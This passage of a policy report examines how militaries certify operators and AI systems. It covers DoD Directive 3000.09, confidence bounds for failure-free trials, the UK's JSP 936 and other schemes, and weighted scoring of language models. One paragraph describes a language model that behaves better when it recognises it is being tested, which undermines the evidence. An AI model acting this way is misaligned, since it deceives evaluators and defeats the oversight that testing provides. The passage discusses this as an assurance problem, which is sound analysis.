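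This result is encouraging about officers' attitudes, but it is weaker evidence about their conduct, because the description of a real system, unlike that of an imaginary one, may be inaccurate. The *Vincennes* crew would probably have said in a survey that they valued accurate data, so such answers may not predict what officers do.

The Pentagon has a waiting list for its courses, so it could test at little extra cost whether they work. It could assign the next places by lottery, then give the same documents with planted errors to those who had taken the course and those still waiting. The people still waiting would be a fair comparison group, unlike West Point's public sample. Testing everyone again six months later, after the software had changed, would show whether the lesson had lasted.

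## Certifying operators: what the certificate says about a person

A commander choosing a crew needs to know whether these operators can use this system, not just whether their course works on average. Armed forces answer that question with a certificate. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires one for people who operate weapons with autonomous functions. Paragraph 2.9.b(7) tells the heads of the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to "certify that operators have been trained" in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The aim is for operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

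Paragraph 2.9.b(8) also requires periodic review of the training. After training, operators and commanders should understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

### What the directive leaves open

A certificate that operators "have been trained" records only past training. It would have been true of the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003. The directive sets no pass mark, names no examiner and gives no expiry date. Paragraph 2.9.b(8) aims at understanding, but it requires only a review of the course, and even an excellent course can leave some graduates without that understanding. The certificate also covers only people who operate a platform or weapon system, so a commander who orders a strike from another building doesn't need one.

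The 2023 version of the directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to develop "workforce certification processes" for the people who test these weapons. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, welcomed this addition in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* because the department can't do the testing without qualified staff. The same reasoning applies to operators, but the directive has no matching process for them.

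The wording of the two duties has changed little since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The 2023 rewrite only widened the first to include rules of engagement that services can reasonably expect to apply. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made another update due in September 2026 and orders a review every year. The memorandum doesn't mention operator certificates, so their future depends on the wording of that update and later ones.

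### Analysts without a certificate

The directive covers only weapon systems, which leaves out most decision-support software. The line is awkward because a "semi-autonomous weapon system" includes a weapon whose software points out possible targets to its operator or ranks targets the operator has selected. If a missile launcher's own software highlights a truck, the service must certify the launcher's operator. But the directive appears to require nothing of an analyst who passes on the same target from a separate program at headquarters. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) also finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI that proposes courses of action to commanders.

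NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Whatever part software played, a crew given such a target has little chance of discovering the mistake. The analysts who handle the data earlier are best placed to catch it, but the certification rule doesn't cover them.

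Other rules fill some of the gap. The department's ethical principles call for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of AI but provide no way to check it. The White House memorandum orders a national security AI curriculum to teach staff how to use AI according to guidance and what its capabilities and limits are, but it mentions no test at the end.

The memorandum also orders a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which should follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules, in the budget office's memorandum M-25-21, call for training and assessment of people who operate high-impact AI, so military analysts could be assessed under the policy.

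According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would require appropriate human judgment in the use of military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Most of the detail concerns system design, such as letting a person intervene and giving them adequate monitoring data, but an analyst with both could still accept a bad target.

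### Attendance, knowledge and performance

A certificate can be evidence that a person attended a course, knows certain facts, or has done the job to a standard while an examiner watched. The vehicle classifier from the earlier example, which is much less accurate under jamming, shows the difference. An operator certified for attendance has sat through the lesson on jamming. An operator certified for knowledge has answered that jamming makes the classifier unreliable. An operator certified for performance has noticed when jamming started, without a warning from the instructor, and stopped accepting the outputs.

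People can know something and fail to act on it. The air-defense adviser on the *Vincennes* would presumably have correctly answered an exam question about his console's altitude display, but under pressure he didn't look at the display.

In the United States, civilians who fly small drones commercially are certified under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules. They must score at least 70 percent on a 60-question multiple-choice exam. There is no flight test, so a person can qualify without ever having flown a drone. Pilots must then refresh their knowledge every 24 months, which they can do with an online course. The certificate shows only that a pilot has passed a test of knowledge, which may be enough for someone photographing roofs.

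Under the Air Force's manual on aircrew evaluation, 11-202 volume 2, drone crew members take written exams and carry out a mission, in the air or in a simulator, in front of a flight examiner. The examiner grades them as qualified, qualified with further training needed, or unqualified. An unsatisfactory grade in any critical area makes the overall result "unqualified", however good the rest was. The qualification lapses unless the crew member passes another check, normally within about a year and a half.

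Two features of this scheme would carry over well to AI. An examiner who simulates an engine failure to test a pilot could as easily plant a wrong target recommendation to test an operator. And if catching wrong recommendations were a critical area, an operator who failed at it couldn't make up for that by working quickly and neatly in other areas.

The value of a performance test depends on its scenarios. An examiner who scored Patriot crews only on their speed against real missiles would have passed the fastest crews without learning how they would respond to a false alarm.

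The services now have a chance to design better certification for robotics operators. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team creating the command set December 4, 2026, as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields and ratings (the Navy's term for enlisted specialties). A career field normally comes with schools and skill levels, so someone will have to decide what a robotics operator must be able to do.

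### A test that an overtruster passes

Suppose an examiner shows each operator 20 recommendations from an AI system, 4 of them wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects each one. The pass mark is 80 percent. Here are four possible candidates:

| Operator | Wrong ones rejected (of 4) | Right ones accepted (of 16) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 16 | 80% |
| Rejects everything | 4 | 0 | 20% |
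| Catches every error but is too suspicious | 4 | 11 | 75% |
| Catches most errors and accepts most good advice | 3 | 15 | 90% |

The overall score mostly rewards agreement with the machine, because the machine is mostly right. The operator who accepts everything therefore passes without looking at any pictures, while the suspicious one fails despite catching every error. The problem grows as the system improves. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, accepting everything would earn a score of about 95 percent.

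Scoring the two columns separately identifies the overtruster, who gets 0 out of 4 for errors caught. Both columns have to count, because an examiner who looked only at errors caught would give full marks to an operator who rejects everything.

Four errors are too few to learn much about anyone else, though. An operator who catches half of all errors in the long run has a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four and a 4 in 16 chance of catching exactly three. If the pass mark is three, this operator passes 5 times in 16, or 31 percent of the time. Requiring all four would cut that to 6 percent, but it would also fail about a third of the operators who catch 90 percent of errors, because their chance of catching all four is only 66 percent.

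Adding errors helps more than raising the mark. The table shows the chance of passing when the mark stays at three-quarters of the errors:

| Share of errors the operator catches in the long run | Test with 4 errors, pass at 3 | Test with 20 errors, pass at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 2% |
| 70% | 65% | 42% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

If half of the candidates were 50 percent operators and half were 90 percent operators, about one in four certificate holders would come from the weaker half after the short test, compared with about one in fifty after the long test. Operators in the middle remain hard to place, and no practical test will distinguish a 70 percent operator from a 75 percent one.

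Retakes undo much of this. A 50 percent operator who is allowed three attempts at the short test has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once, even without learning anything between attempts. With three attempts at the long test, the chance is 6 percent.

### What a better test needs

If one recommendation in five is wrong, a test with twenty errors needs 100 recommendations, which takes less than two hours at a minute each. As in training, the errors should include both missed objects and wrong labels, in the conditions where the system is weak. An operator who is good at catching one kind may not be good at catching the other, so each kind needs its own score. Splitting the twenty evenly leaves only ten errors for each score, and an operator who catches half of the mislabeled objects will still catch at least 7 out of 10 in 17 percent of attempts.

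To certify an operator, the examiner first needs to know the right answers. This is easy when testing truck drivers, but there may be no agreed answer when software recommends whether to attack a bridge. A certificate can then honestly cover only the parts of the job that do have agreed answers, such as noticing that the recommendation is based on month-old photographs.

Candidates in an exam also know to expect errors. An operator who catches 90 percent of them there may catch far fewer in the fourth quiet week of a deployment. A service could measure something closer to ordinary behavior by planting unannounced errors in routine exercises and combining the results over several months. That would also spare operators from having to review 100 recommendations in one sitting.

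A vendor wants its product in use and a unit commander wants a full crew, so both have a reason to avoid failing people. Someone from outside the unit should run the test and keep the cases secret, or operators will memorize the 20 errors without learning how to find others.

### When an update should trigger a new test

After a weapon's first operational test, the directive requires appropriate testing of further changes to make sure they have not damaged critical safety features, and new or altered operating states may need extra tests. The directive doesn't require operators to requalify after these changes. A service could thoroughly retest a missile's new software and then give it to a crew certified on the old version.

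Updates are also likely to be frequent. The directive calls for software that the services can reprogram quickly when something goes wrong. This is sensible, but every quick repair makes the operators' experience a little less relevant. The White House memorandum goes further for AI in general, calling for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay".

A new version number would be a poor trigger for recertifying operators, because many updates change nothing an operator would notice. Average accuracy would also be a poor trigger, because it doesn't show whether the errors are new. Suppose a service runs the same 1,000 images through the old and new versions of a classifier. The old version gets 50 wrong and the new one 40, so accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent. But the two versions share only 10 errors, so 30 of the new version's errors are of a kind its operators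 have not seen.

If operators catch 80 percent of familiar errors and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones, 10 errors get past them with the old version and 23 with the new one (2 familiar and 21 unfamiliar). More than twice as many errors now go uncaught, even though the software has improved.

The trigger should therefore be a change in where the system fails. The engineers who test an update already have most of the data they need to find this out, and the memorandum offers a natural moment to do it. It says that no company should be able to materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Whoever approves the change could also decide what the operators need:

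| What has changed | What operators should do |
|---|---|
| The system makes the same errors in the same conditions | Read a short notice |
| It has new weak spots | Pass a short test on the affected cases |
| It has a new underlying model, a new task or a different display | Take the full test again |
| The unit is moving to new terrain or facing a new enemy | Pass a short test in those conditions, even if the software is the same |

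The last row is based on the directive's rule for when a modified autonomous weapon needs new approval from senior officials. The rule lists substantial changes in algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. All of these except the algorithms can change while the software stays the same. For example, a crew that qualified in the desert has not shown that it can judge the same classifier over snow.

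Commanders will object that constant retesting would leave them without crews. The Air Force's middle grade suggests a solution, since it treats a crew member as qualified while still requiring further training. Similarly, an operator who hasn't yet taken the snow test could keep using the classifier over bare ground. Such limits are harder to enforce in a fast-moving battle than on a training range, and a service that can't enforce them should delay the update unless leaving the fault unrepaired would be worse.

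### Does a certificate shift the blame?

A certificate can also be used to blame the operator. Once a service has a signed record that a sergeant understood the system's limits, it can treat the next bad strike as the sergeant's failure without examining the design, the testing or the order. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the damage in a crash. An Army board recommended a reprimand after Patriot shot down the F/A-18, which gives some reason for this worry.

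A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, quotes a similar NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". But the operator and the chain of command together include many people, and the operator is the easiest to identify.

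One reply is that operators without certificates get blamed anyway, and have less to defend themselves with. A specific certificate records the software version, the conditions and the kinds of error that the operator proved competent to handle. If a commander then sends the crew into jamming that the test never covered, the record is evidence against the commander. The directive supports using the certificate this way, because it requires commanders to employ these weapons in ways consistent with operator training. It also makes the service responsible for certification, so a false or empty certificate is the service's failure.

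The test results also help a service estimate how many errors its operators will miss. An operator who catches 90 percent of errors is very good, but if the system makes 200 errors in a campaign, operators of that standard will miss about 20 without anyone having been careless. A service that knows these figures can't honestly treat a single miss as proof of negligence, and it should have expected those 20 when it decided to use the system.

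This defense depends on records the operator can access. The Senate committee's draft would require systems to keep their target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. With these records, a sergeant could show that the screen had displayed a high-confidence label and no warning. The operator also needs to be able to decline a task outside the certificate without being punished.

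None of this justifies a certificate that records only attendance. It doesn't prove the operator's skill or state any limits the operator can point to, but it does give the service a signature to produce after an accident. The directive's wording, "have been trained", allows such a certificate.

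## Testing and certifying systems: what the certificate says about a machine

An operator's certificate shows, at best, how well a person catches a system's errors. The number of errors that reach the operator depends on the system, which armed forces test and certify separately. A system certificate is an authority's formal statement that a system meets specified requirements for specified uses. Its value depends on how well the test results apply to those uses.

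### From a test result to a claim

Suppose a service wants to certify the vehicle classifier for telling buses from troop carriers. A claim that operators can depend on it needs five things:

1. A requirement, which defines a failure and sets an acceptable rate, such as mistaking fewer than 1 bus in 100 for a military vehicle.
2. Test conditions, such as daylight photographs of buses taken by the service's own drones.
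3. A result, which records how many trials testers ran on a named software version and how many it failed.
4. A scope of use, which limits operators to conditions like those in the test.
5. Monitoring, which checks that real use stays within the scope and that the failure rate has not risen.

A loose requirement undermines the testing and certification that follow. If buses make up 2 percent of traffic and the service requires only 98 percent accuracy overall, a classifier that mistakes every bus for a troop carrier can pass.

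Engineers write out these connections in an assurance case. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes an assurance case as a structured document that sets out the argument for a top-level claim, such as that a system is safe enough for its use. The document also states the context that limits the claim, divides the argument into strands and gives evidence for each. The paper applies this method to a computer model of UK airspace.

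*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reduces the method to a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them. Testers always collect evidence from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures. The evidence supports a claim about the system in the field only as far as each of these matches real operations. A service with a claim and plenty of evidence but no sound argument connecting them has only "the appearance of assurance."

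For the classifier, the argument might be that buses near the front look like the buses in the test photographs. If drivers there start covering their windows with steel plates, that argument no longer holds, even though the test results are still accurate.

Judging such an argument takes skill, and two assessors may disagree. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with industry and other interested parties about using assurance cases for certification. One problem they raised was how to find objective criteria so that different auditors would reach the same result. Another was that a supplier might hide the inner part of its case to protect trade secrets. A military authority would then have to approve the case after reading only part of it.

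Readers of an assurance case also need different things from it. Razin and Alexander point out that operators need to understand what a system does and when to expect it to work, while a regulator may need more explanation of how it works. A service could therefore give bus-spotting analysts a one-page version that reads "daylight, paved roads, no snow." The certificate can't affect whether the analysts' trust is warranted unless something like that page reaches them.

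In the United States, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that defense programs prepare for assurance during development, establish it and then maintain it during operations. Official guidance already covers much of the testing. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to an imagined program and found that those rules, together with CDAO's testing guidance, directly support defining acceptable performance and measuring behavior across the system's intended conditions. This finding concerns the documents, and good guidance does not guarantee a good test. In GAO's survey, four offices out of ten reported no requirements that matched the responsible AI tenets.

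### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers show the classifier 300 buses and it gets all of them right. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails may not fail in 300 tries. If its failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. At any higher failure rate, the chance would be smaller.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is above about 30, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

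| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The bound means that a classifier with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would fail at least once in 95 percent or more of such tests. A classifier right at the limit would still get through about one test in twenty without a failure. The 95 percent is not the probability that the classifier is good enough.

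The table shows why the Patriot tests before 2003 were weak evidence about friendly aircraft. Even if 300 simulated flights had all gone perfectly, the failure rate could still have been 1 percent, which would have meant about 400 misidentified aircraft over the 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the war. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 flights without a mistake.

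Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed to show that a system's failure rate is below 1 percent. With one failure, testers need about 470 trials, and with two they need about 630. They may prefer to fix the fault and test again, which is reasonable as long as they restart the count from zero, because the earlier successes were with the old software.

A vendor can cheat by restarting a failed test without fixing anything. A classifier with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through a batch of 300 trials without a failure. If the vendor runs ten batches, the chance that at least one is perfect rises to about 40 percent. A service that sees only the perfect batch will mistake it for strong evidence. It needs the full record of trials, including any that the vendor labels as practice.

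The trials must also be independent, meaning that the result of one should not help predict the next. Three hundred photographs from three flights may not be independent, because each flight has its own light, height and weather. In the extreme case, where all the photographs from a flight succeed or fail together, the testers have only three trials, and the upper bound is 63 percent.

Averaging across conditions causes a similar problem. If 270 of the 300 trials took place in clear conditions and 30 under jamming, the bound for jamming alone is 9.5 percent. A certificate that gives the overall bound of 1 percent would mislead a unit that expects jamming most of the time.

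Simulation can supply large numbers of trials cheaply. Razin and Alexander argue that a simulation has to be realistic only in the respects that matter to the question, so a crude landscape may be enough to test how a system makes many of its decisions. But a crude landscape isn't enough to test whether a camera can detect a bus through dust. Thirty thousand simulated flights test the software only in situations the programmers thought to simulate, and the programmers might leave out a detail like the Tornado's faulty transponder.

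Operators' willingness to use a system cannot replace these numbers. According to research that Razin and Alexander cite, people struggle to start trusting a system that performs below about 70 to 85 percent, depending on the task. A system can therefore win its operators' trust and still fail a thousand times more often than 1 in 10,000.

### Enemies, updates and general-purpose models

All these figures depend on real cases resembling the test cases, and an enemy will try to make sure they don't. Suppose the classifier misreads 1 paint pattern in 10,000, so that it fails 0.01 percent of random tests. An enemy who discovers that pattern can paint it on every truck, which raises the failure rate for those trucks to 100 percent without any change to the software.

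Testers can use a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to look for weaknesses in the system. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, it has shown only that the system can withstand that team for that long. A real enemy has more time and may have captured a drone to practice on.

After an update, operators may no longer be using the software that was tested. If a vendor updates the classifier every month and the service wants to show that each version's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the service needs 30,000 trials per version, or 360,000 a year. A computer can run stored photographs through a new version overnight, but no service can repeat 30,000 live flights every month.

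If testers reuse the same photographs, engineers who learn which ones the software gets wrong will work on those. After a few rounds, a perfect score may mean only that the software can handle that collection. A separate team can prevent this by keeping the photographs secret and regularly replacing them.

General-purpose language models are harder to test because they have no fixed task. The same model may draft a supply request, translate an intercepted message and suggest how to capture a bridge. If a headquarters uses it for 100 kinds of task, testers need 30,000 successful trials in total to show a failure rate below 1 percent on each. They also need an agreed definition of failure for each task. Linguists can usually agree on whether a translation is wrong, but two good officers may disagree about how to capture the bridge.

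A language model might also behave differently in a test than in real use if something in its input shows that it is being tested. For example, testers might put two versions of a model in a simulated computer network and find that the newer version attacks other systems less often, but that its output also states more often that it is being tested.

The lower attack rate could mean that the newer version is safer or that it behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognizes, and it recognizes 270 out of 300. Only the other 30 trials are then informative about its behavior in the field, and 30 successes leave an upper bound of about 10 percent on its failure rate. Testers can't just exclude the trials in which a model says it is being tested, because it can recognize a test without saying so. They can make tests look more like ordinary work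 and check records of real use for problems that never appeared in tests.

### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936, deals directly with several of these problems. It covers defense projects that include AI, from office software to weapons, and distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do.

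The compulsory requirements are demanding. Teams must define the conditions a system is designed for and test it across all of them, including at the boundaries and in unusual but realistic cases. They must also show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside those conditions. After an update, they must test both old and new behavior, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting," in which new training destroys an ability the software had. If they test the system on one set of hardware but will use it on another, they must analyze the differences. They must also keep the data for training, testing and independent verification separate.

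Other provisions are only recommendations. Teams "should" provide evidence that they have tested enough, such as how much of the intended range of conditions their tests covered. A team could therefore comply with every "must" and still leave an outsider unable to tell how thorough its tests were.

JSP 936 sets no maximum failure rate. Teams must show that their system meets the performance targets they set, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. This is sensible, because a tool that sorts email doesn't need 30,000 trials, but it means the risk rating determines how much evidence a team needs. The toolkit for rating ethical risk is in Part 2, which was not available to the general public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a team has rated its project's risk too low.

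Where AI replaces a person or an older system, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This is a realistic standard, since people also make mistakes. But the comparison has to be made separately for each condition. If conditions are mostly clear, the classifier in the earlier example would pass on average, even though it does much worse than an unaided operator under jamming. Software mistakes are also less varied than human ones, because every copy of a program will make the same mistake on the same photograph, while tired analysts will probably make different ones.

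Monitoring is compulsory "at an appropriate rate," which leaves a lot to local judgment. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs a day and its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. It would take about a month to have a 95 percent chance of producing even one failure, and someone would still have to recognize it. For rare but serious faults, monitoring the operating conditions may therefore give an earlier warning than counting failures, since a unit can notice snow, for example, on the first morning. JSP 936 also requires monitoring of these conditions.

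JSP 936 does not lead to a single certificate for each system, and the ministry declines to publish a list of compliant systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does its task, not on what the task is, so the same idea could pass or fail depending on choices made during the system's life. Approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. Defense organizations can approve projects with minor or moderate risk themselves, while the most serious cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Each organization's executive board must also send that official an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

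The rules treat operators' trust as a matter for training. JSP 936 calls it essential that training include unusual cases that stress the operator and the system, so that users can calibrate their trust under different conditions. It also requires teams to involve users in testing, including after updates. But it doesn't require anyone to measure, before a system enters service, whether operators' trust is calibrated.

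The cover note to JSP 936 describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state," because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organizations that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will do so. A "must" in the policy is therefore binding, but in practice an organization may start with only a plan to comply.

A year later, the main results were organizational. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reported that 17 defense organizations had each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, and described progress as at a "formative stage." These officers check that their organization has suitable processes, but they don't test or certify systems. Their annual statements all named a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge. The shortage is a serious weakness because the policy relies so heavily on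 the judgment of the people applying it.

The ministry's Defence AI Centre added an AI Practitioner's Handbook in 2026. The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes its templates for "model cards," which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and for "system cards," which cover the larger system around it. The distinction is useful because a good classifier can still fail if a poor camera supplies its images. The handbook also sets out what evidence teams need and whom they should take problems to, and it treats assurance as a repeated process. Its section on law and ethics was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

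Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 in June 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty in applying them, including whether evidence and argument are adequate and how people interact with AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They concluded that the policy provides a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organizational skills. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends contracts that suit the way AI works and a larger market of trusted suppliers and assessors. Contracts matter because a ministry that has bought only a finished product may have no right to the data it needs to test the next version.

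### India, NATO and the European Defence Agency

India launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) on October 17, 2024. It covers reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy (The Week, 2024). The framework defines evaluation criteria, and accompanying guidelines give developers measures for meeting them, according to India's defense research organization (DRDO, 2024). Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare* credits the work to the Scientific Analysis Group and reports that General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defense staff, stressed that systems must both work as intended and withstand enemy attacks.

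The framework is a useful start because it gives Indian developers and evaluators a common set of questions, but certification also requires someone with the authority to refuse a certificate. Gowri (2025) describes two other bodies, the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, which provide strategic guidance and support for adopting AI. An agency that exists to help the forces adopt AI would be an awkward choice to decide whether to refuse certificates.

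NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI. JSP 936 said in November 2024 that the standard was still in development and that its results would influence later British rules. A common standard could help allies fight together, because without one a British commander who receives target data from another country's software would have to repeat that country's tests or accept its word. But even under a common standard, test results from one theater would not carry over to another. A classifier that passed in southern Spain would still need testing over snow before a unit used it in northern Norway.

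In *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), the European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among EU countries, presents a case study of a drone operator whose battalion is facing a larger force. Enemy jamming often cuts her link to her drone. A new AI mode can track an armored vehicle and steer the drone into it without the link, but the AI can't tell enemy vehicles from her own side's.

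She sees enemy vehicles approaching fast through clouds of dust. Steering by hand might fail if the link drops, as a colleague's just did. The AI might fail because of the dust and the vehicles' speed. She turns on the autonomous mode and approves the target after her teammate confirms that the vehicles are still far from friendly forces. The video cuts out several hundred meters from the target. Her teammate, watching through another drone, tells her that the vehicle has stopped.

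She can infer very little about the next attack from this success. One success in one trial leaves an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate, as the table of trials shows. The agency suggests that she would benefit from an estimate of how well the drone can hit its target in the conditions she faces. She should also learn in training whether a drone that loses its target will look for the same vehicle or choose another. This is vital to know when the AI can't recognize friendly forces, because she can't call off the attack once the link is gone.

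An operator could not answer either question from a certificate that the drone hits 90 percent of moving vehicles, and hits on friendly vehicles could count toward that figure. The case study is non-binding guidance, but it shows more clearly than a list of principles what an operator needs from a certificate.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who approves or signs | Does the result bind? | Where operator trust comes in | Published progress |
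|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, JSP 936 | Performance, safety, security and ethics, including behavior outside the intended conditions | Depends on the ethical risk, up to ministers | Yes, though organizations may plan a route to compliance | Training in calibrated trust | Senior officers in 17 organizations, annual statements and a handbook |
| India, ETAI | Reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy | The launch statement describes evaluators, not a signing authority | Presented as criteria and guidelines | Not among the five principles | Framework and guidelines, 2024 |
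| NATO review board | Responsible use of AI | Depends on the final standard | Depends on the final standard | Depends on the final standard | Standard in development in November 2024 |
| European Defence Agency | Human factors and ethics, among other topics | Nobody | No | Calibrated trust as an aim of design and training | Guidance with a case study, May 2025 |

### Can a weighted score certify a language model?

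None of these schemes gives a commander a quick way to compare language models. Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, proposes one in an Air University paper called *Trust but Verify*, the same title as Roff and Danks's article. Perry adapts the way officers judge subordinates and applies it to models, using three qualities. Character is how well a model's output fits military ethics and aims. Competence covers truthfulness, robustness and privacy. Control is whether people can understand the model's output, trace it and hold someone responsible for it.

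Perry then gives each measure a weight for military use. The highest, 1.5, goes to factual knowledge and to staying accurate when a prompt is misleading. Avoiding invented facts gets 1.4, resistance to typing errors and other messy text gets 1.3, and privacy gets the lowest weight, 0.8, because military networks are already secure. Perry compares 13 models using data from TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark. Models from OpenAI and Meta performed best overall, while one from Mistral AI ranked second on internal knowledge but did poorly on almost everything else.

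Setting priorities openly lets evaluators weight the same behavior differently for different jobs. Perry notes that civilian safety tests reward a model for refusing to discuss malware, although a military cyber defense team needs one that will discuss it. A commander who disagrees with a weight can also see it and argue about it, which is impossible when a vendor just calls its model "mission-ready."

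Perry did not calculate weighted scores because the benchmark's measures used different scales. Instead, the paper compares the models by judgment, with more attention to the heavily weighted measures. Perry could not score control because the benchmark had no data on it. The paper proposes two future measures for control and suggests that, until they exist, commanders ask whether they can understand a recommendation and trace it to its inputs. Perry calls the resulting table a "field guide," not a final verdict.

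Another problem with the scoring is that the number of tests for a quality can easily matter more than its official weight. The comparison table has six rows for privacy, each with a weight of 0.8, and one row for internal knowledge, with a weight of 1.5. Adding up the rows would give privacy a total weight of 4.8, more than three times that of internal knowledge, although Perry considers privacy the least important quality.

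A total score also lets strengths make up for a dangerous weakness. Suppose two models take three tests scored out of 100, weighted as Perry suggests:

| Test | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding invented facts | 1.4 | 60 | 80 |
| Coping with messy text | 1.3 | 100 | 80 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 1.2 | 100 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | 85.6 | 80 |

Model A wins, although it does far worse on invented facts, the most heavily weighted test. If an intelligence staff needs at least 75 on that test, Model A is unfit for the job, however good its other scores. The Air Force's rules for aircrew avoid this problem by failing anyone who is unsatisfactory in a critical area. A certificate for a language model should likewise require a minimum for each essential quality in each intended use. Weighted scores could then help a buyer choose among the models that pass.

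The benchmark is also a poor match for military work. Perry acknowledges that its ethical questions reflect general moral intuitions and do not closely follow the principles that govern US military conduct, so they can't be used to test whether a model would correctly apply the rules of engagement for a particular operation. The comparison includes GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models had overtaken by the time the paper came out in March 2026, and scores for those versions are no evidence about their successors. Perry's suggestion of testing models in simulated planning exercises with red teams is better because it would produce evidence about the work staff want the models to do.

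### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Every figure in a certificate depends on testers being free to report failures. In 1983, the US Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee weapons testing independently. The office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether they work in combat. A major program normally can't go into full production before that report. Alexander, Razin's co-author on the guide to testing trust, worked at the office. In its plans, the office recognized the need for methods to assess how AI systems perform, both operationally and ethically.

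In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons deliveries. The department expected to save about $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the smaller staff might be unable to oversee critical programs adequately.

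The complaint about duplication has some basis, because the military services run their own tests and an outside office inevitably repeats part of the work. Delay is also a problem, since troops may have to fight with older and worse equipment while they wait. But the services want their programs to succeed, so a second opinion is worth some duplication. The Army, for example, praised Patriot's performance after 1991 despite Hawley's warning.

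The order did not remove the office's legal duties, so a much smaller staff has to meet them. This could weaken the testing of AI more than the testing of older technology. Testers already know how to judge a gun or an armored vehicle, but they are still working out how to test software that changes every month. Research into new methods is also easier to postpone than a report required by law.

With fewer people to attend trials, the office could focus on checking the arguments that connect the services' results to their planned uses. It would need to see how many trials each service ran, the conditions, the version tested and the batches that failed.

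## Reviews a system must pass before it is fielded

Before a system is fielded, named officials review it and decide whether to approve it. They weigh the test results together with evidence about law, doctrine and training. A test office can't make this decision, even if it is free to report failures. It might certify that a drone mistakes fewer than 1 bus in 100 for a troop carrier, but whether that is good enough depends on how many buses use the road, what the drone is carrying and what the troops would do without it.

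An official who has to sign off on a system before it is fielded has a reason to ask about the batches that failed. If a drone later hits a bus, investigators can question that official as well as the operator. The incentive to ask is a little weaker when several officials sign, since each may assume that another one read the test report.

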